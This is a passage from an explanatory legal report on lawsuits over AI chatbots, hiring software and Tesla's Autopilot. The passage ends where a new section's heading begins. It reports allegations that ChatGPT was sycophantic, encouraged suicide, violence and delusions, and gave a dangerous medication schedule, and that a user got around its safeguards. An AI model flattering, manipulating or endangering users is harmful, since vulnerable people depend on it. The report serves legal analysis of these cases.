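Design claims may survive even where Section 230 applies. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat feature displaying users' speed encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, let them sue because they accused Snap of designing a dangerous product, not of publishing someone's message. State judges in San Francisco do not have to follow that decision, but they may find it persuasive.

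### Misuse and breach of the terms

OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited them from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The company says Adam broke these rules. His parents' lawyers answer that he used ChatGPT the way OpenAI designed it to work.

Misuse is a good defence when the maker could not have foreseen it. A chair manufacturer, for example, should expect people to stand on the seat to reach a shelf. A developer whose chatbot directs users to crisis services expects some users to be suicidal. OpenAI will therefore find it hard to argue that conversations with suicidal users were unforeseeable, though it could still argue that Adam deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards.

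Contract terms also bind children less firmly than adults. Garcia cancelled, or "disaffirmed", any contract that Sewell had made with Character Technologies, as the law generally allows for minors. The company would also have had difficulty calling a 14-year-old's use unauthorised, because the service was rated for ages 12 and over.

The terms are even less useful when the victim never used the chatbot and so never agreed to them. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and directed them at his mother, according to Fortune (2025).

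### Causation when a person takes their own life

Judges have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. The main exceptions involve defendants who had custody of the person, such as hospitals or jails. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of Sewell. Conway still found a duty of care, because Florida law requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk they can control to take precautions, and Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers when they released it.

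That ruling established only that the defendants may have owed Sewell a duty. Garcia would still have had to prove that breaching it caused his death. California, where most of the cases against OpenAI are pending, has its own rule from *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 appeal decision. A careless party may be liable for a suicide if its carelessness caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die, but generally not if the person could have resisted. The requirement is less strict for intentional wrongs.

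OpenAI points to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. His parents can reply that the chatbot need not have been the only cause of his death, and that a vulnerable teenager is the kind of user who needs a safer design. The chat logs are a more detailed record than courts usually have after a suicide, but they cannot establish causation on their own. People in distress may talk to a chatbot more because they are already getting worse, and a jury would have to estimate what would have happened with the safer design.

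When a user kills someone else, the parties also dispute whether the developer had a duty to warn anyone. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The first half of that defence is weaker in the cases over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that seven lawsuits filed in federal court in San Francisco allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police. Edelson, which also acts in these cases, says OpenAI has admitted that it did not alert the police and that Altman apologised publicly. But knowing of a danger does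 not always create a duty to report it. California has required psychotherapists to protect identifiable victims since 1976, and the families would need a court to impose a comparable duty on a company with millions of chatbot users.

### More lawsuits from users and families

In November 2025, OpenAI was sued in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Discovery should show whether internal documents contain such warnings. If they do, they would be important evidence of what the company knew.

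Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal case against OpenAI about three weeks after his mother's estate sued, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it because the California state case would not resolve all the claims, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

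Five more private lawsuits followed on 13 and 14 October 2026. One is a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data, and the other four are individual cases in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT caused psychosis in two of them, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, and that both are recovering. Unlike users whose families are suing over their deaths, Hill and Works can testify about what they believed and why.

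The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into conversations about Stoic philosophy that convinced him life was suffering. He died by suicide in April 2026. The line between design and words is harder to draw in his case than in *Garcia*, because a book about the Stoics can contain the same ideas, and courts do not treat those ideas as a product. The family's better argument is that ChatGPT raised these subjects without being asked and, after he expressed suicidal thoughts, neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

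On 27 October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had produced a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, much as Nippon Life accuses it of practising law. Their claim about causation may be simpler than the Raines', because it concerns a medical effect rather than a decision to die.

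### The nine state lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides, according to Stan. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states coordinated their work and share lawyers, but each is suing in its own courts. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other users that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper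 consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

A state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can usually win by showing that what the company told the public was misleading, without proving that the product caused a particular death. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, because it does not protect misleading advertising. But the states will have to identify statements specific enough to be false. A claim that an app is suitable for 13-year-olds can be tested against evidence, whereas a general claim to be trustworthy may be too vague. Any penalties generally go to the state, not to bereaved families.

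As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's injury or death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that the families in San Francisco did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### The European Union's new directive

Conway had to rely on cases about games and taxi apps to decide whether software could be a product, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines it as one. The directive's preamble expressly includes AI systems. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules, though a substantially updated AI system can count as a new product.

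The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, which could include psychosis like that alleged by Hill and Works. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after sale.

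The rules on evidence would help a family suing a chatbot developer. If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the developer does not disclose the evidence as ordered;
- the family shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
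- the family shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

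The disclosure rule mostly brings European claimants closer to American plaintiffs, who already have broad rights to documents through discovery. The presumptions are a bigger advantage, but they may not resolve the hardest issue in the suicide cases, since judges could disagree about whether suicide is typically consistent with a defect such as excessive agreement with the user. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files. European courts may therefore have to separate a chatbot's design from its words, as Conway did. European claimants will not receive punitive damages under the directive, and national law determines whether they can recover money for grief.

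### Pending bills in the United States

The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in autumn 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate the same autumn, would require age checks and ban AI companions for minors. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

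A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, after Sewell and Adam had died, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

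## Software that screens job applicants: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the software discriminates. But Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has held that applicants can sue a company in Workday's position, and has let older applicants across the country join the case.

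Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. His CV lists his work history and a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and approximate age. He says he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection less than an hour later. He also alleges that Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. Some employers made applicants take a personality test, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on such tests.

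### How a software company can count as an employer

Mobley relies mainly on three federal statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race and sex, among other grounds. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects disabled people. All three mainly regulate employers but also cover employment agencies. In January 2024 Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because its allegations did not place Workday in any of the covered categories Mobley relied on, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

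Mobley rewrote the complaint, and on 12 July Lin let much of it continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Each statute defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this wording only makes employers liable for their agents' wrongs, as agency law usually does. Lin held that the agent can be liable too, if the employer delegates a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

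Workday met that test on the facts alleged, because its software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying each employer's criteria. By contrast, Lin wrote, a spreadsheet's maker is not an employer's agent if the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. Her ruling also goes further than *Moffatt*, where Air Canada was held responsible for a chatbot on its own website, because Workday screens applicants for other companies.

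At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical supplier that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know about the design, so they would not be discriminating intentionally. Unless the supplier counted as their agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. An agency finds workers for employers, but Mobley found the jobs himself and dealt with Workday only after deciding to apply.

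A weakness of the agency theory is that an agent ordinarily works under the control of the person it acts for, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Lin relied on employers' lack of tight control to distinguish *Miller v. Maxwell's*, a 1993 appeals decision that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII. Chang (2026) answers in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers keep a right of control even if they never use it, because they can end the contract, switch features off or overrule a rejection. This argument is persuasive for an employer that sees every application, but less so for one that never learns whom the software has rejected. An appeals court may want a fuller discussion of control than Lin's order provides.

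### Discrimination without intent

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She let Mobley continue with his disparate impact claim, which requires no proof of intent. He must show a significant difference in outcomes between groups, identify a specific practice and prove that it caused the difference.

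A minimum height for security guards, for example, excludes more women than men even if the employer didn't intend it to. Under Title VII, the employer can defend the rule by showing that the job requires it. Under the age statute, the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rough test for such differences, called the four-fifths rule. Suppose a program passes 50 of 100 younger applicants and 30 of 100 older ones. The older group's pass rate is 60% of the younger group's. The agencies generally regard anything below 80% as evidence of disparate impact, so the program would have had to pass at least 40 older applicants to meet the guideline. The agencies wrote the rule for race, sex and ethnic group, so it is only an analogy in an age case.

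Courts also look at statistical significance, because the ratio does not show whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 people in each group, a program that treated both alike would produce a gap this wide less than once in 100 tries. If the program passed five of ten younger applicants and three of ten older ones, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance could easily explain a difference of two people. If it passed 50% of a million younger applicants and 49% of a million older ones, the ratio would be a reassuring 0.98, but chance would almost certainly not explain a difference of 10,000 people.

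Even a gap too large for chance does not prove that the software caused it. The same totals of 50 and 30 could come from two jobs:

| | Younger applicants who pass | Older applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Job B | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| **Both jobs** | **50 of 100 (50%)** | **30 of 100 (30%)** |

Within each job, the program passes older and younger people at the same rate. The overall ratio is 0.6 only because most of the older people applied for the job that is harder to get. An expert who pools results from thousands of employers must therefore compare applicants for similar jobs. Pooling can also hide discrimination. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass an overall bias audit while systematically screening out Black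 applicants.

Mobley had no pass rates to cite in his complaint. Lin compared his 100 rejections to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him. That comparison is generous to Mobley because his applications share one CV, and any weakness in it unrelated to race, age or disability could have counted against him every time. His record also does not show how often younger or white applicants with similar qualifications are rejected. Lin required only a plausible allegation at that stage, but Mobley will need those comparisons to win.

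### Older applicants join the case

In May 2025, in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. It is open to anyone aged 40 or over who has applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and was "denied" a recommendation by its AI. The ruling is provisional. Lin considered only whether Mobley had made substantial allegations that the applicants faced a common policy, and Workday can ask her to break up the group once the evidence has been gathered.

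Workday says its customers make the decisions. It said it does not recommend applicants or screen them out, and that customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations". One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match as, for example, strong, good, fair or low. An employer can still interview someone with a low score, but Lin thought such a score could amount to a denied recommendation, because Mobley's claim covers taking part in a decision as well as making it. She excluded people whom the software filtered only by criteria the employer had chosen.

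Workday's argument may work better for disputing causation than for disputing that it acted as the employers' agent. If employers mostly ignored the scores, a biased score would have kept few people from getting an interview. Records of how often employers interviewed people with low scores could show whether this was the case.

Workday also objected that "hundreds of millions" of people might join, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. That figure is for applications, not people, and includes applications from people under 40 and applications to employers that had the AI switched off. Lin replied, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." In July 2025 she expanded the group to include people assessed by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired the year before.

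Her *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set out three stages. Applicants first list the employers they applied to on an online form, and an outside administrator checks whether those employers are Workday customers that used its AI. Applicants with a match may join the case. The lawyers then ask the employers what the software had recommended, and anyone found ineligible can still be dropped.

Mobley's side had to pay for the notices, which went out on social media rather than on Workday's platform. This was a poor way to reach people who had already entered their details there. A press release from Mobley's lawyers, reposted by KCCR Radio, gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining.

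The plaintiffs' lawyers were due to ask for certification of a wider class action on 16 January, but a week earlier they requested six more months. Lin's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) found strong signs that they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had received a list of Workday's customers in October but had not demanded evidence from any of them. Lin cancelled the deadline but told the lawyers to explain the delay and how they would avoid another.

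### The age claim on appeal

Workday also argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, agree. A 2017 decision from Lin's own court held that applicants can bring such claims. Workday said the court had deferred in that decision to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, and that *Loper Bright*, a 2024 US Supreme Court ruling, had ended such deference. According to Chang, Lin answered that the 2017 decision did not depend on deference. Bussing summed up Lin's order of 6 March 2026 as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

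In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit because she thought doing so would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with the other two appeals courts, the whole collective will lose its age claim after years of work, whatever the evidence shows about the software.

### Federal retreat and California law

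Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 with a brief citing its guidance on AI in hiring. The agency withdrew that guidance in January 2025. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). Chang explains that private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute and an executive order cannot remove it.

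The age statute contains no such passage. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims by older employees in 2005, but Justice Antonin Scalia cast the fifth vote in deference to the EEOC. Chang's argument therefore supports Mobley's race claim more strongly than the collective's age claims.

The change in policy may matter less in practice than it seems. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI. But private lawyers now have to pursue these expensive cases with less help.

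California law has moved in the opposite direction. Regulations in force since October 2025 define an employer's agent to include a company that uses automated software to screen applicants for the employer. On 22 June 2026, Lin let Mobley and three other named plaintiffs sue under the state's employment discrimination statute, even over jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that under this statute Workday is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

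Lin also let one plaintiff claim that the software disadvantages people with past illnesses. The plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the tools pick up signs such as medical leave, according to HR Dive. Workday said after the ruling that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", Sellers reported. That would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it does not answer a disparate-impact claim, because software can mark someone down for a career gap without any data on the diagnosis that caused it.

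### Who can see a fault and who can correct it

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided what evidence Workday must hand over, in what may be the most important ruling for proving the case. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege.

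Mobley's experts could run their own tests if they had the applicants' records, but Beeler did not order Workday to produce those either. The records belong to Workday's customers, and she found that Workday had no legal right to demand them. A year earlier, Lin had been more optimistic about getting the records, noting that Workday hosts the data and that its contracts allow access under a court order. Some customers have told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday for the records. Beeler urged both sides to work out a solution.

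She did order Workday to produce government reports on its own workforce, since the company uses the same tools to hire. These reports are a limited substitute because the standard one, the EEO-1, counts employees by race and sex but not by age, and it omits rejected applicants.

The dispute over records shows why suing only employers would work badly. Each employer Mobley applied to would see only one or two rejections, too few to show bias. Even an employer that checked the scores of 30 applicants could not tell bias from chance. Workday's software handles applications for thousands of jobs, so with access to the results, Workday could detect a small difference between groups and correct it for every customer.

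Employers are better placed to correct other faults. They write the job requirements, choose which features to switch on and decide whether to interview someone with a low score. If a shop requires a recent degree for a job that does not need one, and the software accurately applies that requirement, the shop should be responsible for the result. Lin already made this distinction in her spreadsheet example.

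The hardest cases are those in which the employer and the software both contribute to the bias. Mobley alleges that one Workday tool learns which candidates an employer has favoured and then recommends more like them. Workday says the tool only connects customers to other companies' products. If Mobley is right, the software repeated the employer's bias. Holding both companies responsible would make sense, because the employer could have changed how it chose candidates and Workday could have tested what the tool was learning. The agency theory allows this, since making Workday liable does not release its customers from liability.

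Liability will improve the software only if someone measures its results. Workday's contracts bar the company from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order, and Beeler's ruling lets it keep its lawyers' tests private. Workday could ask its customers for permission to compare pass rates by age, race and sex, and publish the ratios. Applicants and employers could then see a problem without waiting for a lawsuit.

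## Driver-assistance software before a jury: Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot has reached a jury verdict, while those over chatbot deaths and hiring software have so far produced early rulings and settlements. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla must pay about $243 million unless it wins its appeal.

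### The crash

Beth Bloom, the federal judge in Miami who presided over the case, set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot combined cruise control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Engineers class Autopilot as a "Level 2" system, meaning the driver must watch the road and remains responsible throughout.

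On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, on a mostly unlit two-lane road. Autopilot limited the cruise control to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, which overrode the limit but left Autosteer on. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car went straight across and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and Angulo as they stood beside it.

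The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and gave only a visual alert. McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

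### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the design

Before the trial, Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2025). Angulo and Benavides Leon's family could still argue that the design was dangerous and the warnings inadequate, even if the car had worked as Tesla intended.

The plaintiffs complained that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on the road where McGee crashed. The plaintiffs said Tesla should have blocked it there by geofencing, which restricts a feature according to the car's position.

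The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla did too little to make drivers pay attention. The car checked for hands on the wheel but had no camera tracking the driver's eyes. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot, but McGee often got it back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. He had 23 strikeouts in three months, and Tesla recorded them without significantly restricting his use. On the drive that ended in the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

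Finally, the plaintiffs said the car should have warned McGee or braked when it detected the obstacles.

The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings testified that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. McGee knew it was his job to stop at stop signs, but he said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Cummings acknowledged she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" or Tesla's on-screen messages confused drivers. She and the plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot.

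### Tesla's defence

Tesla blamed McGee alone. In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) pointed out that he drove this road every week and had stopped at the sign dozens of times, always by pressing the brake pedal. For at least the last 20 seconds before the crash, his hands were on the wheel and his foot was on the accelerator. Tesla argued that he was therefore driving the car himself, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

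Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the technology available when the product was made. According to Tesla, more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only a Cadillac used geofencing and only four cars watched the driver with a camera. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel and needed mapped roads, while Autopilot followed lane markings. Emergency braking systems at the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. If they had also reacted to objects beside the road, cars would have braked for "phantom threats" and risked being hit from behind. Tesla also tested top-rated 2019 cars and said none could have avoided the crash.

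Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers that speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone is dangerous. The car displayed a reminder to stay alert whenever McGee turned on Autosteer, and Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. McGee never read the manual, and Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning cannot have caused an injury if nobody read it.

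Tesla's evidence about 2019 cars is a strong answer to the braking complaint. It is less convincing on geofencing and cameras, since some cars had them and both were therefore possible. The Florida statute refers to the state of "scientific and technical knowledge", which differs from what most manufacturers chose to do.

McGee's foot on the accelerator helps explain why the cruise control did not brake, but not why Tesla let a driver with 23 strikeouts keep using Autosteer on a road where, according to the manual, it was not meant to be used.

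The plaintiffs' case is weakest on causation. With geofencing, McGee would have had to steer for himself, but he might still have reached for his phone. The strikeouts help the plaintiffs more, because Cummings thought that the changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot by the day of the crash. The jury needed only to find it more likely than not that a better design would have prevented the injuries.

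### The missing crash data

After a serious crash, a Tesla sends the company a "snapshot" of data from its cameras and other sensors. The plaintiffs began asking for this data in May 2023, and Tesla told them it had never received the snapshot.

In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

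The hacker used the snapshot to make a video, which the jury watched. It showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the car had identified the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, so an alarm at that point would have given a man bent over his phone little chance of stopping. The plaintiffs also claimed that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds away, when a warning would have been more useful.

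The plaintiffs asked Bloom to enter a default judgment against Tesla, the penalty Affable Avenue received in *Flycatcher*. She refused in April 2025 in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent but found too little evidence of bad faith, and the plaintiffs' experts had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering and analysing the data.

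The jury still heard a lot about the dispute. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its central copy of the data. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of it could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the car's defects. Tesla calls this the most egregious problem with the trial.

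This gives Tesla a serious argument for a new trial. The snapshot was important evidence, but how Tesla lost track of it is weak evidence of whether the car was safe. Jurors could reason that a company hides data because it knows its product is dangerous, but that inference requires Tesla to have hidden the data deliberately, and Bloom had not found that it did. Cummings later told a reporter she thought the punitive damages were due to a cover-up.

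### Advertising as evidence of safety

A Tesla commercial released before McGee bought his car said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the car's radar would detect anything large or dense and make the car brake, even for "an alien spaceship". Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

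There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements. But one Florida test for a defective design is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's public claims can shape those expectations even if a particular driver never hears them. Bloom therefore allowed statements about Autopilot in general and excluded those about future or fully self-driving cars. Tesla says the plaintiffs repeatedly ignored this limit, and that Musk had also warned that Autopilot did not account for stop signs.

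Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said in closing arguments that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Years after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, concluded that the name could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

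Tesla's survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. The result helps both sides because it suggests that the ordinary driver was not confused, but also that Tesla could expect a minority to misuse the system.

Buyers can also sue over the advertising itself, even if there was no crash. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that buyers cannot sue as a group without proof that all of them saw the web page in question. What each buyer saw matters more there than in a crash case because the buyers say the advertising deceived them.

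### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. It found McGee 67% responsible, so Tesla owes only 33% of that amount. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share for each plaintiff, from which the full losses can be worked out:

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
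| Benavides Leon's estate | $59.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
| **Compensatory damages** | **$129.0 million** | **$42.6 million** |
| Punitive damages | | $200.0 million |
| **Total owed by Tesla** | | **$242.6 million** |

The plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's share of the losses, about $86.4 million, from Tesla. They had already settled with him separately. The jury's fault percentages do not reduce the punitive damages, because they punish Tesla for its own conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) corrected an earlier figure of $329 million, which included McGee's share.

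### What punitive damages require

To win punitive damages in Florida, a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant's conduct was intentional or grossly negligent. Tesla cites a Florida Supreme Court decision that requires a manufacturer to have shown a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter", not merely to have sold a defective car.

*Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash* (Bolado, 2025) reports that Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because there was enough evidence that Tesla knew of dangers linked to Autopilot. For example, after an earlier fatal crash, federal investigators had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond, and it argues that NHTSA later rejected the recommendations.

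The biggest threat to the punitive award may be *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case. In 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages in that case, noting that Tesla had warned drivers and followed industry practice. Federal judges applying Florida law must reach the same result when the facts are essentially the same. The plaintiffs may best distinguish *Banner* by pointing to Tesla's record of McGee's strikeouts, which concerned one driver's repeated misuse.

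Tesla also argues that the award is too large. It says Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages a defendant owes, or about $128 million here. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. Tesla further argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to what it owes in compensatory damages, which would reduce its total bill to about $85 million. That is still more than the $60 million settlement offer Tesla rejected before trial (Electrek, 2026).

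### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Florida, Georgia and Alabama. It argues that the verdict does not show which complaint about the car the jury accepted, and that the court must therefore order a new trial if the evidence for any one complaint was insufficient. This argument could be important because the evidence on braking was weaker than the evidence on driver monitoring.

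In July, business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more. This concern is reasonable for automatic braking but applies less well to geofencing, because the complaint there was that Tesla let drivers use a feature where its own manual told them not to.

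Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. But a driver can be mostly to blame for a crash even if the manufacturer knowingly sold a dangerous design.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

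### A trial that Tesla won

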